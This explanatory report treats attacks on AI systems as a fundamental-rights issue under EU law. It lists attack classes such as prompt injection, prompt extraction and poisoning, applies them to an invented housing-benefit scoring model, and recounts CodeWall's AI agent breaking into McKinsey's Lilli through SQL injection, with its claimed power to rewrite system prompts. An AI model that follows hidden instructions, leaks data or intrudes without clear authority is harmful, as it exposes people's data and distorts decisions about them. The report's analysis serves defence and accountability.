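# Attacks on AI systems that extract personal data or manipulate outputs, and why they are a fundamental rights issue

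## What attackers can reach in an AI system and whose rights are at stake

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained model and the software, data stores, instructions and servers used to run it. Like any other information and communication technology (ICT), it has weaknesses that outsiders, employees or suppliers can exploit. The two results that matter most to people outside the organisation running the system are data extraction and output manipulation. In data extraction, someone obtains personal data without authority from the system's files, its answers or the model itself. In output manipulation, someone causes the system to give answers or decisions that its operator did not intend. Public bodies, employers, banks and hospitals enter information about people into these systems and use the results to make decisions about them, so an attack can infringe the fundamental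 rights that constitutions and treaties guarantee. In Europe, the main texts are the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Suppose a city's housing office receives more applications for housing benefit than its caseworkers can read in time. It buys a system built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue and answer text. The software company that supplies the system took a general-purpose model and trained it further on 40,000 of the office's closed case files. The model reads each new application, gives it a priority score from 0 to 100 and adds a short reason. Caseworkers start at the top of the list. An applicant near the top has an answer in two weeks, while one near the bottom may wait four months, and by then the landlord may have begun an eviction.

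### The parts of the system

Security work usually starts with a list of assets. An asset, in the definition of ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, is "anything that has value to an individual or organization" and so needs protection. The housing office's system has seven that matter here:

- The training data are the 40,000 closed files, with incomes, rent arrears, diagnoses, family histories and the decision that a caseworker took in each.
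- The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and they determine how the model turns an application into a score. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines.
- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the office wrote and that the model receives before each application. It covers what counts as urgent, how to treat incomplete files and what to keep from applicants.
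- The retrieval store is a collection of documents that the model searches as it works, including the benefit rules, letters to and from applicants, and medical certificates.
- The logs record every application, score and reason, with the time and the name of the caseworker who opened it.
- The query interface is the ordinary way in. Applicants have a web page where they file and see their score; caseworkers have a fuller screen.
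- The hosting is the rented servers, storage and accounts, at a cloud company, on which everything else runs.

ENISA's own list is wider, with six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. The caseworkers and their approval routine therefore count as assets too. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States add the specialised chips and run-time software that a model needs.

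Recital 76 in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, explains the Act's cybersecurity duty. It distinguishes attacks on "AI specific assets", such as training data sets and trained models, from attacks on the system's other digital assets or the "underlying ICT infrastructure". In the housing system, the training data, weights and system prompt are AI-specific assets, while the hosting is part of the underlying infrastructure.

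The store, the logs and the interface are harder to classify because they are ordinary databases and web pages that a model reads from or answers through. Copying the retrieval store with a stolen password is ordinary database theft. An applicant who hides an instruction to the model inside an uploaded medical certificate attacks the same store, but this attack is possible only because a language model reads it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such a model receives data and instructions through one channel, which attackers exploit by hiding commands in the data.

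Specialists disagree somewhat about whether attacks on the model or on the computers that host it deserve more attention. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), likewise assumes that ordinary protections against intruders are already in place. Smith and Ingram think this misses the likelier route, because an ordinary intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, which may fail outside the laboratory. They base this judgement on earlier research and their own experience, not on a count of incidents, and limit it to cases where the attacker already has access to the system's computers.

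It still seems right for the housing office. An outsider querying the model may need thousands of attempts to recover one passage of a case file, while a stolen administrator's password gives access to the whole store at once. The theft can also be quick. ENISA (2026) cites an industry figure of 72 minutes for the median time between an intruder's first access and the removal of data.

AI systems need both general ICT security and AI-specific protections. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) treats an AI system as one set of assets inside an organisation's ICT and recommends adding AI-specific protections to the existing ones. ETSI (2026), a European standards body, has since published a baseline security standard for AI systems, reasoning that AI brings risks, such as data poisoning, that traditional software did not have.

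### Extraction, manipulation and the classes of attack

Security engineers want every asset to have three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the asset. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it and that it works as its operator intended. Availability means that the people who need it can use it in time. Data extraction breaches confidentiality, and output manipulation breaches integrity. An attack on availability, such as flooding the model with inputs that take unusually long to process, would keep every applicant waiting but would not disclose any files or change any rankings.

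Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same division, but one of their terms can mislead. They write "privacy compromise" where most engineers would write "breach of confidentiality", and the term covers a company's secrets as well as people's. Copying the software company's weights is a privacy compromise in their terms, even if no personal data leak. For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which a user gets around the operator's restrictions to obtain forbidden output.

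The definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues, and the column on access draws also on Kiribuchi and colleagues.

| Attack class | The attacker ... | Access it takes | Property breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | works out from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Attribute inference | infers an unknown sensitive detail about a person in the training data from details already known. | Queries and some facts about the person | Confidentiality |
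| Property inference | estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of applicants with a disability. | Queries or weights | Confidentiality |
| Data reconstruction | rebuilds individual training records from what the trained model gives away. | Weights, or very many queries | Confidentiality |
| Training data extraction | gets a generative model to reproduce training text that it has memorised. | Many queries | Confidentiality |
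| Model extraction | recovers a model's design, weights or behaviour by questioning it. | Very many queries | Confidentiality |
| Prompt extraction | gets a language model to reveal its system prompt. | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompt injection | types instructions that override the operator's. | Queries | Either |
| Indirect prompt injection | places instructions in content that the system will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. | A document or web page that the system reads | Either |
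| Data poisoning | adds or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. | Part of the training data | Mainly integrity |
| Model poisoning | changes the model's weights, or supplies a model with harmful behaviour already in it. | Weights | Mainly integrity |
| Evasion | alters an input so that the trained model misjudges it. | The input, with queries or weights to find the right alteration | Integrity |

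Some of these attacks help attackers carry out others. Vassilev and colleagues describe membership inference as a building block for training data extraction, and model extraction as a step towards attacks that require knowledge of the weights. A single technique can also cause different kinds of damage, so knowing how an attacker got in is a poor guide to what the attacker did next. Kiribuchi and colleagues list eleven kinds of damage to AI systems and name prompt injection as a cause of six, from leaks of internal data to the takeover of connected systems.

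### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Without one, calling a system secure means little, because the housing office's web page might withstand attacks from every applicant and still give no protection against a technician at the cloud company.

Attackers' goals vary even in so small a setting. A fraudster wants bank details in bulk, a landlord wants to know whether a particular tenant has ever claimed benefit, an applicant wants a higher score, and an official with a grudge wants some group of applicants to have lower ones. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU* reports that public administration topped ENISA's list of targets in the EU, at 38%. Most of that was political activism and espionage against diplomatic and governmental bodies, so the figure is weak evidence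 about benefit offices.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into three grades by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the same interface as ordinary users. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would withstand the strongest possible attacker.

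An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of a generative system's training data, control of the model, control of outside resources that the model reads, and query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs and see outputs.

Every applicant to the housing office has query access, and how much they can learn from it depends partly on how detailed the answers are. A score of 71.4 with a written reason reveals more than the single word "high". Kiribuchi and colleagues therefore list less detailed output among the defences against membership inference. This makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, since Vassilev and colleagues report successful attacks on models that return only a label.

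An attacker with full access to the weights can calculate how to manipulate the model's output instead of relying on trial and error. If *s(x)* is the score the model gives to an application *x*, with the text converted into numbers, this attacker can compute the gradient of *s* at *x*, which gives the direction in which small changes to the application would raise the score fastest. Someone with only query access has to submit an application with an alteration *δ*, compare *s(x + δ)* with *s(x)*, and try again with a different *δ*. The office can limit how many applications a person files and check its logs for odd patterns, but neither measure restricts an attacker working privately on a copy of the model, and the office cannot recall that copy.

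An outsider can narrow the gap in two ways. The first is model extraction: Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact copying through queries is impossible, but an attacker may need only an imitation that scores applications much as the original does. The second is possible if the software company started from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The attacker can then develop inputs against the public version and try them on the office's model, because inputs that work on one model often work on another.

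Someone who steals a copy of the model's weights can study the model and perhaps recover passages of case files from it, but the theft does not change the office's rankings. To change those, an attacker must replace the weights the office runs or tamper with the model's input.

This is where the attacker's position comes in. An outsider has no authorised access beyond what any applicant has. An insider misuses access that the office gave them; ENISA counts contractors in this group and warns of careless insiders, who might corrupt a data set by accident, alongside malicious ones. A supplier is another organisation that handles the system's data as part of the service, here the software company and the cloud company. In the housing system their reach would look roughly like this:

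| Position | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Their own score and reason, and anything the model lets slip in its answers, such as parts of the system prompt or memorised case files | Their own application and attachments, and any public web page that the system consults |
| Insider | As a caseworker, other people's files, scores and log entries; as an administrator, also the training data, system prompt and weights | As a caseworker, case notes and decisions that may become training data; as an administrator, the system prompt, the store, the logs and the weights in use |
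| Supplier | At the software company, the training data and weights; at the cloud company, whatever the office stores or processes there without effective encryption | At the software company, the model and every later update; at the cloud company, the servers and the files on them |

An attacker can move from one row to another. An outsider who steals a caseworker's password gains the caseworker's access, and one who breaks into the software company gains the supplier's access. ENISA uses the term "inside-out" for attacks that arrive through a trusted update or a compromised component, so the attacker starts inside the defences.

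Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which an attacker uploaded a harmful package to a public software index under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. The standard installer gave priority to the public index, so some developers received the false package, which collected usernames and files from their machines and sent them out. These developers had done nothing unusual, and a housing office whose supplier was one of them could also have been affected without doing anything unusual.

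### Four rights and three groups of people

Four articles of the Charter are repeatedly at stake when AI systems fail in these ways. The Charter binds EU institutions, and also national authorities when they implement EU law. The housing office does so when it processes personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. One applicant has left a violent partner, and her application contains her new address and the reason for the move. If someone copies the retrieval store and the partner finds her entry, she is less safe at home, and no later payment or apology can make the address secret again.

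Article 8 protects personal data as such. It entitles people to have their data processed fairly and for specified purposes, and to see and correct what others hold about them. It overlaps with Article 7 but also covers information that is not intimate. If a tenant-screening firm uses membership inference to learn that a man's file was among the 40,000, it knows that he once claimed housing benefit, even though it has not read the file. He gave the office that information for one purpose, and a landlord can now use it for another.

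Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. An insider who adds a sentence to the system prompt can push applications that mention a disabled child towards the bottom of the list. Each family sees only its own score, so it has no reason to suspect a pattern. ENISA warned more generally in 2020 that breaches of integrity can lead automated systems to classify people wrongly and shut them out of services.

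Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before a tribunal. A family that does appeal needs to know how the office reached its decision. If the insider has also altered the logs, or if the office never recorded changes to the system prompt, the judge may see a low score and a plausible reason and have no way to discover the interference. The family then has no means of contesting the loss of its benefit.

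None of the people in these examples owns the system. The software company owns the model, and the office owns the files and logs. The data is mostly about past applicants and their children, former partners and landlords, while the output is used to judge this year's applicants. Some individuals belong to two of these groups, but the owners, the people in the data and the people being judged often barely overlap, and an attack can harm one group without affecting another. A competitor who steals the weights may cost the company a lot of money but harm no applicant, if the model has not memorised any case files. Someone who reorders the list may cost the office nothing, because it still handles the same number of applications and pays out about the same total, but the money goes to different households.

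For this reason the owner's loss understates the harm, and an owner who considers only its own loss will spend too little on security. In an invented example, a protective measure costs the office €50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. A leak would cost the office €500,000, so the measure saves it an average of 4% of that, or €20,000 a year, and the office declines. But if a leak also does an average of €300 of harm to each of the 40,000 people in the files, the total loss is €12.5 million, and the measure prevents €500,000 of expected harm a year, ten times its price. In general, if *c* is the cost, *Δp* the reduction in probability, *L* the owner's loss and *H* everyone else's, the owner buys protection when *c < Δp · L*, although the measure is worth having whenever *c < Δp · (L + H)*.

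Fines and damages can move part of *H* into *L*, but only when somebody notices the attack and traces it. Putting a price on the harm is also artificial in a case like that of the woman with the secret address. ENISA described the same problem, observing that organisations that see security purely as a way to reduce their own expected losses can always postpone spending on it. ENISA started instead from Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security to increase with the risk to people's rights and freedoms. On ENISA's reading, the "asset" to be protected includes people's unhindered exercise of their rights as well as the information itself.

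## Two court rulings on weak data security

European judges were treating weak data security as a rights issue well before companies sold language models to public offices. Most of the reasoning is in two judgments. *I v. Finland* (2008), about a hospital's patient register, comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law. Neither case involved AI. In both, an organisation kept personal data in a system that the wrong people could read, and someone whose data it held went to court.

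### A patient file open to colleagues

The applicant in the Finnish case worked as a nurse in a public hospital's eye clinic from 1989 to 1994. She was HIV-positive and was a patient at the hospital's infectious diseases clinic. Hospital staff had free access to the patient register, which showed diagnoses and treating doctors. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. She told her doctor that summer, and the hospital then restricted access to her file to the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name.

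In 1996 she asked the regional authority to find out who had opened her file, but nobody could tell. The register showed only which departments had made the five most recent consultations, not which people, and the system deleted these records once the file went back to the archives. She sued the health authority and lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened the file unlawfully. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 of the other side's legal costs.

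The suspected attackers were insiders with no reason to read the nurse's file. But she could not name any of them, and she did not argue in Strasbourg that the hospital had disclosed her data deliberately. She would have had little basis for a complaint if Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, had only forbidden the authorities to interfere.

The European Court of Human Rights therefore asked whether Finland had met its positive obligations. A positive obligation is a duty to take steps to secure a right, beyond the duty not to breach it. These steps can include rules on how private individuals treat one another. A state can fail in this duty by leaving a file unprotected, even if nobody can show who read it.

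The judges therefore counted the missing log against Finland, although the Finnish courts had counted it against the nurse. They held that the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping when they required her to prove a link between the lax access rules and the spread of the news. She would have been in a stronger position if the hospital had limited access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened the file. The judges called it decisive that the register violated Finland's Personal Files Act of 1987, which required the hospital to secure data against unlawful access. The open access and the thin log both contributed to that violation, but the log explains how a Finnish court could believe her and still rule against her.

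Finland had replied that staff followed detailed instructions and a legal duty of secrecy, and that a hospital cannot check every request in advance because doctors often need records urgently. Urgency is a fair reason not to check requests in advance, but a poor excuse for keeping no log, since recording a name delays nobody and the hospital did start logging every consultation in 1998. Finland also said she could have sued. The judges answered that possible compensation afterwards was not enough and that Article 8 required "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place. They unanimously found a violation and awarded her €8,000 for distress, plus legal costs. They rejected her claims for lost earnings and the sale of her home because they saw no sufficient causal link.

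The judgment has limits as a precedent. The hospital had plainly broken a national statute, and the judges stressed how sensitive information about HIV is. It is less clear how they would have ruled on less sensitive data, such as records of rent arrears, or on a country with no such statute.

### Six million people in the Bulgarian tax files

In July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that attackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from the agency was on the internet. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, identified as VB in the judgment, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510). She feared that somebody might use her data, or might blackmail, assault or even kidnap her, but she did not allege that anyone had used the data. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's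 security was at fault. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR.

Five articles of the GDPR matter here. They apply mainly to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller was the revenue agency in the Bulgarian case and is the housing office in the earlier example.

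- Article 5(1)(f) sets the principle of "integrity and confidentiality": the controller must process data with appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss or damage.
- Article 32 turns this into a working duty. Controllers, and suppliers that process data for them, must choose measures that suit the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art and the cost.
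- Article 33, as adopted in 2016, requires the controller to report a breach to the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
- Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected when the risk to them is likely to be high.
- Article 82 gives anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement a right to compensation.

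Claims often depend on the notification duties, because people cannot sue over a breach they have never heard of, though these duties were not in dispute in the Bulgarian case. In a recent example, data on 1.2 million people was stolen from Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate in August 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026), the data came from 18 years of payments, the directorate had not followed several mandatory security requirements, and the incident was reported late.

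In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held first that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to provide security appropriate to the risk, not to prevent every breach. It also requires them to be able to demonstrate compliance, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved that they had not complied.

The controller must, however, prove that its security was appropriate. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people whose data was held had to prove that the security was inadequate. A taxpayer has no way to inspect the agency's servers. National courts must also examine what the controller actually did. They identify the risks and the possible consequences for people, then check whether the measures suited them. A policy document is not enough, and an expert's report is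 not always necessary or sufficient to settle the question.

A controller also cannot escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage, for instance by showing that its own lapse did not cause it.

On the last issue, VB's fear, the judges held that fear of future misuse can count as non-material damage if the national court finds it well founded in the claimant's particular circumstances. They did not decide whether VB's fear was well founded. According to the court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), the national court decides the dispute, but it and other national courts facing a similar issue must follow the judges' interpretation.

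The two courts differ on how much security the law requires. The Strasbourg court refers to protection "to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access", which no working database can provide. The Luxembourg court's test, a level of security appropriate to the risk, is more practical. The courts might well decide actual cases the same way, since a register open to a whole hospital would fail either test.

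### How much harm a claimant has to show

Six weeks later, the same chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union limited claims based on fear that personal data will be misused, in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024). A man had bought a household appliance on credit at a German electronics shop. Another customer jumped the queue, and staff gave him the appliance and the buyer's contract papers, which showed the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. An employee got everything back within half an hour, and the referring court accepted that the other customer had not learned what the papers contained. The buyer argued that the other customer could have copied them.

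The judges ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse cannot give rise to compensation, and that the risk is purely hypothetical when no third party became aware of the data. They added that compensation under Article 82 is meant to repair the damage, not to punish, so a more serious infringement does not by itself justify a larger award.

Courts spent much of 2025 and 2026 on cases that fall between VB's and that of the man at the counter. In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case against the German bank Quirin Privatbank. An employee had sent a message about an applicant's salary negotiations to someone else whom the applicant knew, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. The court ruled that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant demonstrates that he has them, according to Allnutt and Becker (2026) in *GDPR damages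 for loss of control in the EU*.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone further. Its November 2025 judgment concerned a music streaming service whose supplier had failed to delete users' data after its contract ended. Some of that data was later offered for sale on the darknet. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court repeated its established position that losing control over personal data is enough to count as damage. The court also held, as Allnutt and Becker explain, that because each theft increases the loss of control, an earlier leak of the same data does not defeat a claim and can affect only the amount awarded.

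The Court of Justice of the European Union's latest ruling on this point, *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (March 2026), concerned a request for access to personal data rather than security. An Austrian man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later to see the data the shop held on him, and claimed at least €1,000 when it refused. The optician said he did this routinely to collect damages. The court confirmed that damage includes loss of control over personal data and has no minimum threshold, but the claimant must show that he actually suffered damage and that his own conduct was not its determining cause.

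Allnutt and Becker read this as support for the German position, but the wording seems to support either side. If loss of control is itself the damage, a claimant seems to have nothing more to prove once the data are exposed. Yet the judges insist that nobody may presume damage from the infringement alone.

National courts elsewhere have been stricter about proof of harm. *Violation du RGPD* (Wery, 2026) describes a French case in which the bank Natixis dismissed an employee who had, among other things, clicked on its fake phishing emails six times and typed insults into the login fields. An appeal court awarded him €5,000 because the bank's breach of the GDPR in gathering the evidence had "necessarily" harmed him. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that reasoning and required proof of concrete damage. The law firm Littler reports that Denmark's Supreme Court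 considered claims by four citizens after a municipal computer was stolen, and found that the negative emotions they described were not enough to justify compensation.

### Objections to treating security as a rights matter

One objection is that fundamental rights bind states more than companies. Nobody can bring a company before the Strasbourg court, and the operators in the two main cases were a public hospital and a tax authority, so neither judgment answers the objection on its own facts. Inside the EU, legislation largely answers it. The GDPR places the same security duties on an electronics shop or a bank as on a revenue agency, and the claimants against MediaMarktSaturn and Quirin Privatbank relied on the same Article 82 as VB. Positive obligations give states a reason to pass and enforce such laws. In a country with no comparable statute, the objection would still largely hold, because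 the injured person could complain only that the state had failed to protect them.

Ordinary security and contract law offer some protection, but not enough. A security manager can weigh cost against likelihood without the Charter, and PYMNTS's *The GDPR As a Cyber Risk Management System* treats the Bulgarian ruling as part of the law of managing cyber risk. But contract law mainly protects the parties to the contract. Taxpayers have no contract with the revenue agency. The streaming customer had a contract with the streaming service, but the service's supplier failed to delete his data. Security law also has limits. Finland had an adequate statute in 1992, yet the nurse lost in every Finnish court that heard her claim. SCL's *Data Security and Human Rights* (2008), published five days after the Strasbourg judgment, concluded that legislation and remedies are not enough without effective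 protection in practice.

The more serious worry is that if every misdirected message violates a fundamental right, the term "fundamental rights violation" no longer singles out grave cases, and the nurse's case is in the same category as that of the man with the newsletter. The usual reply is that courts require proof of damage and keep awards modest. Linklaters' *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation* cites German regional courts that awarded €50 and €100, sums that, according to a Munich court, people sometimes see as "symbolic".

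Even at €100 each, compensating the 1.2 million people in the Latvian files would cost €120 million. Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the Court of Justice, told Latvian television that all of them had a right to compensation for moral harm and need not wait for anyone to misuse the data. She also said that the state could not cope if everyone sued, and suggested waiving vehicle inspection fees instead, Daily Baltic reports. Her remarks were not a ruling, and they go further than the case law, which requires each claimant to demonstrate damage.

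Requiring proof of damage therefore only partly answers the concern about diluting rights. It limits who receives money under the GDPR, but it does less to limit claims that rights were violated, since the Strasbourg judges found a violation without any proof that a colleague had opened the file. A better safeguard is that both courts looked for a real failure of protection before holding anyone responsible.

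Under its contract with the software company, the housing office can claim for its own losses. Anyone who suffers damage can claim under Article 82, including a former partner or a child whose details appear in an applicant's file. They have to show that they suffered damage and that an infringement caused it, while the office has to prove that its security was appropriate, which in practice means producing access logs, test results and a list of who could open what.

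The definition of harm also changes. The woman who left a violent partner has a strong claim once her new address is on the internet, even before he uses it, because her fear is well founded. An applicant whose printed letter went to the wrong desk and came back unread probably has no claim. The same rules cover the office's retrieval store and logs, and would cover the model's weights if the weights contain personal data.

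### From leaked files to altered decisions

Both rulings concern data extraction. Neither court had to consider an attacker who changed a score or a decision, so applying their reasoning to output manipulation is an inference. The strength of that inference depends on what the attacker altered.

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful "alteration" as well as disclosure, and Article 32 lists alteration among the risks that a controller must consider. Article 5(1)(d) separately requires personal data to be accurate. An applicant's priority score is personal data because it is information about an identifiable person. If a housing official opens the database and changes a stored score from 82 to 31, the Bulgarian holdings seem to apply almost unchanged, so the office would have to prove that its security was appropriate and could not simply blame the official.

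Suppose instead that the official edits the system prompt so that the model produces the 31 itself. The system has then generated a wrong record, though nobody has altered a stored one. Article 32 also requires the ongoing integrity of "processing systems and services", which seems broad enough to cover the prompt. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, takes a similarly broad view of integrity. It gives the example of a hospital where tampered data could lead to patients receiving inadequate procedures, and cites both Article 32 and the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. The accuracy principle is less certain to help, because a priority score is partly a judgement and the office could dispute that any particular number is accurate.

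The reasoning is weakest when one applicant cheats. If someone hides an instruction in a medical certificate and the model gives that application a 99, everyone below it moves down a place, though their own scores don't change. One of them may wait longer and lose a home, but nobody has altered or disclosed that person's data, so the two rulings provide little basis for a claim.

Applicants would also face a different problem of proof. After a leak, people often know that their data are out but struggle to show damage, whereas a manipulated decision may cause obvious damage, such as four months without housing benefit, while the interference stays hidden. *I v. Finland* is most applicable to this problem of hidden interference. An office that kept no record of changes to its system prompt should not win because the applicant cannot prove that the prompt was changed. The applicant would still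 have to show that the tampering caused the loss. A record of the original prompt would help with that too, since an expert could run the same application under both versions and compare the scores.

The Charter supports part of this. The GDPR's preamble lists discrimination among the harms that a breach can cause, and Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination. Altering a system prompt to disadvantage families with a disabled child, as in the earlier example, would cause that kind of harm. But if an official acted secretly and against the office's wishes, finding that the office itself had discriminated would probably require something like a positive obligation.

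In *Brillen Rottler*, the Court of Justice relied on the Article 47 right to an effective remedy when it held that people can claim damages for being refused access to their data. Its reasoning extends to a refusal to correct the data. A family with a suspicious score could therefore use both rights to find out what happened, if the office still has the records. *I v. Finland* does not settle whether missing records breach the right to a fair hearing. The nurse complained that the burden of proof had denied her a fair trial and an effective remedy, but the European Court of Human Rights had already found a violation of her right to private life and saw no need to decide the point.

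## The 2026 intrusion into McKinsey's AI assistant Lilli

One flaw can expose an AI system to both data extraction and output manipulation. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent from the security firm CodeWall broke into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had read and write access to Lilli's entire live database within two hours. The database held the staff's conversations with Lilli and the instructions that governed its answers.

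McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. More than 40,000 employees can use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. They send it over 500,000 prompts a month.

### How the agent got in

CodeWall had no password and no inside information. Its founder, Paul Price, says he is its only employee. He told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked an AI model for high-profile organisations with published rules for outside security testers, and that the model picked McKinsey. He said the break-in cost $20 in model usage.

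The agent first found the technical documentation for Lilli's programming interface, which McKinsey had left on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where a system accepts requests from other programs. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, which meant the database could execute part of a user's input as a command.

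A request to such an endpoint is like a paper form with labelled boxes to fill in. Lilli's software treated the contents of the boxes as plain text, which is the standard protection. But it copied the labels directly into the command it sent to the database, and whoever sends a request can choose the labels as well as the contents. The database's error messages repeated those labels, which revealed the flaw. Over fifteen attempts, the agent used these messages to work out how the command was built, until the database began returning live records.

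The agent also found that Lilli returned some records to anyone who supplied the right identifier, without checking whether that person was entitled to see them. CodeWall says it read individual employees' search histories by combining the two flaws.

SQL injection is one of the oldest known software flaws, but attacks through the labels are uncommon. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed this flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used scanner also missed it. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, calls the attack plausible but expresses less confidence in the claim of full read and write access within two hours, because CodeWall published too little technical detail to support it.

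CodeWall reported the flaws to McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

Price argues that McKinsey's published policy for outside testers authorised the test. According to the commentary, however, nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. If it did not, the agent obtained the data without authority, even if CodeWall had good intentions. The dispute matters less to McKinsey's employees, because anyone else who found the endpoint could also have used it.

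### What the agent read and what it could reach

CodeWall's figures are very large, but most of them describe what the agent could have read.

| What CodeWall reports | What it contains | What is known about access |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Staff discussions of strategy, clients, finances and mergers, in plain text | Reachable; CodeWall has not said how many the agent retrieved |
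| 728,000 files | PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and other documents | The agent could reach the file names; access to the files themselves is disputed |
| 57,000 user accounts | The people registered on Lilli | The agent retrieved at least one employee's identifier |
| Search histories | What individual employees were working on | CodeWall says the agent read some |
| 3.68 million retrieval-store passages | McKinsey's research, with storage locations | Reachable |
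| 95 model configurations, including system prompts | How McKinsey instructed Lilli and what it restricted | Apparently read, at least in part |

Accounts differ on whether the intrusion exposed the files themselves or only their names. CodeWall lists "728,000 files" and says the names came with download addresses. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, the same number refers to file names, and a person close to McKinsey says the files were stored separately and were "never at risk".

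The independent commentary's main criticism is that CodeWall mixes up what the agent could reach, what it opened and what it copied out. A database can return a row count of 46.5 million without returning any of the rows, so the headline figure may be only a count. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, and it told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems.

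McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else. This finding is compatible with most of CodeWall's account, which mainly described data that CodeWall could have accessed rather than data it did access.

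McKinsey's assurance covers clients' information but not employees', even though CodeWall's clearest claim about personal data is that the agent read employees' identifiers and search histories. A finding of "no evidence" is also reliable only if the logs would have recorded any access, and McKinsey has not described its logs. The Finnish hospital had no evidence of unlawful access either, because its register had never recorded who opened a file.

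The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* classes the case as an incident rather than a theoretical weakness because CodeWall reported unauthorised access to a live system. It lists McKinsey's employees among those allegedly harmed.

An employee in the EU who claimed compensation would benefit from the Bulgarian tax ruling, which requires the controller to prove that its security was appropriate. McKinsey could point out that standard tools had missed the injection flaw, but it would find it harder to justify 22 endpoints that required no login. The employee would still have to show actual damage, such as a well-founded fear that their data would be misused.

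### One database change that could alter every answer

McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database as the chat messages. CodeWall says anyone with write access could therefore have replaced a prompt with one command in a single web request. The new prompt would have shaped the answers to everyone whose questions used it. The attacker would not have needed to change the program code, and code changes are what companies usually review and test.

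Nobody has reported that CodeWall or anyone else changed any of Lilli's prompts. CodeWall says it could have manipulated Lilli this way, but it has published no proof that a write to the live system would have succeeded.

CodeWall suggests that an attacker with such access could slightly alter financial models or risk assessments, so that consultants gave clients bad advice. The attacker could also instruct Lilli to include confidential details in its answers, which staff might then paste into outside documents, or delete the instructions that stop Lilli from disclosing internal data. The altered advice would probably be the hardest to catch, because each answer would look normal and come from a tool that staff trust.

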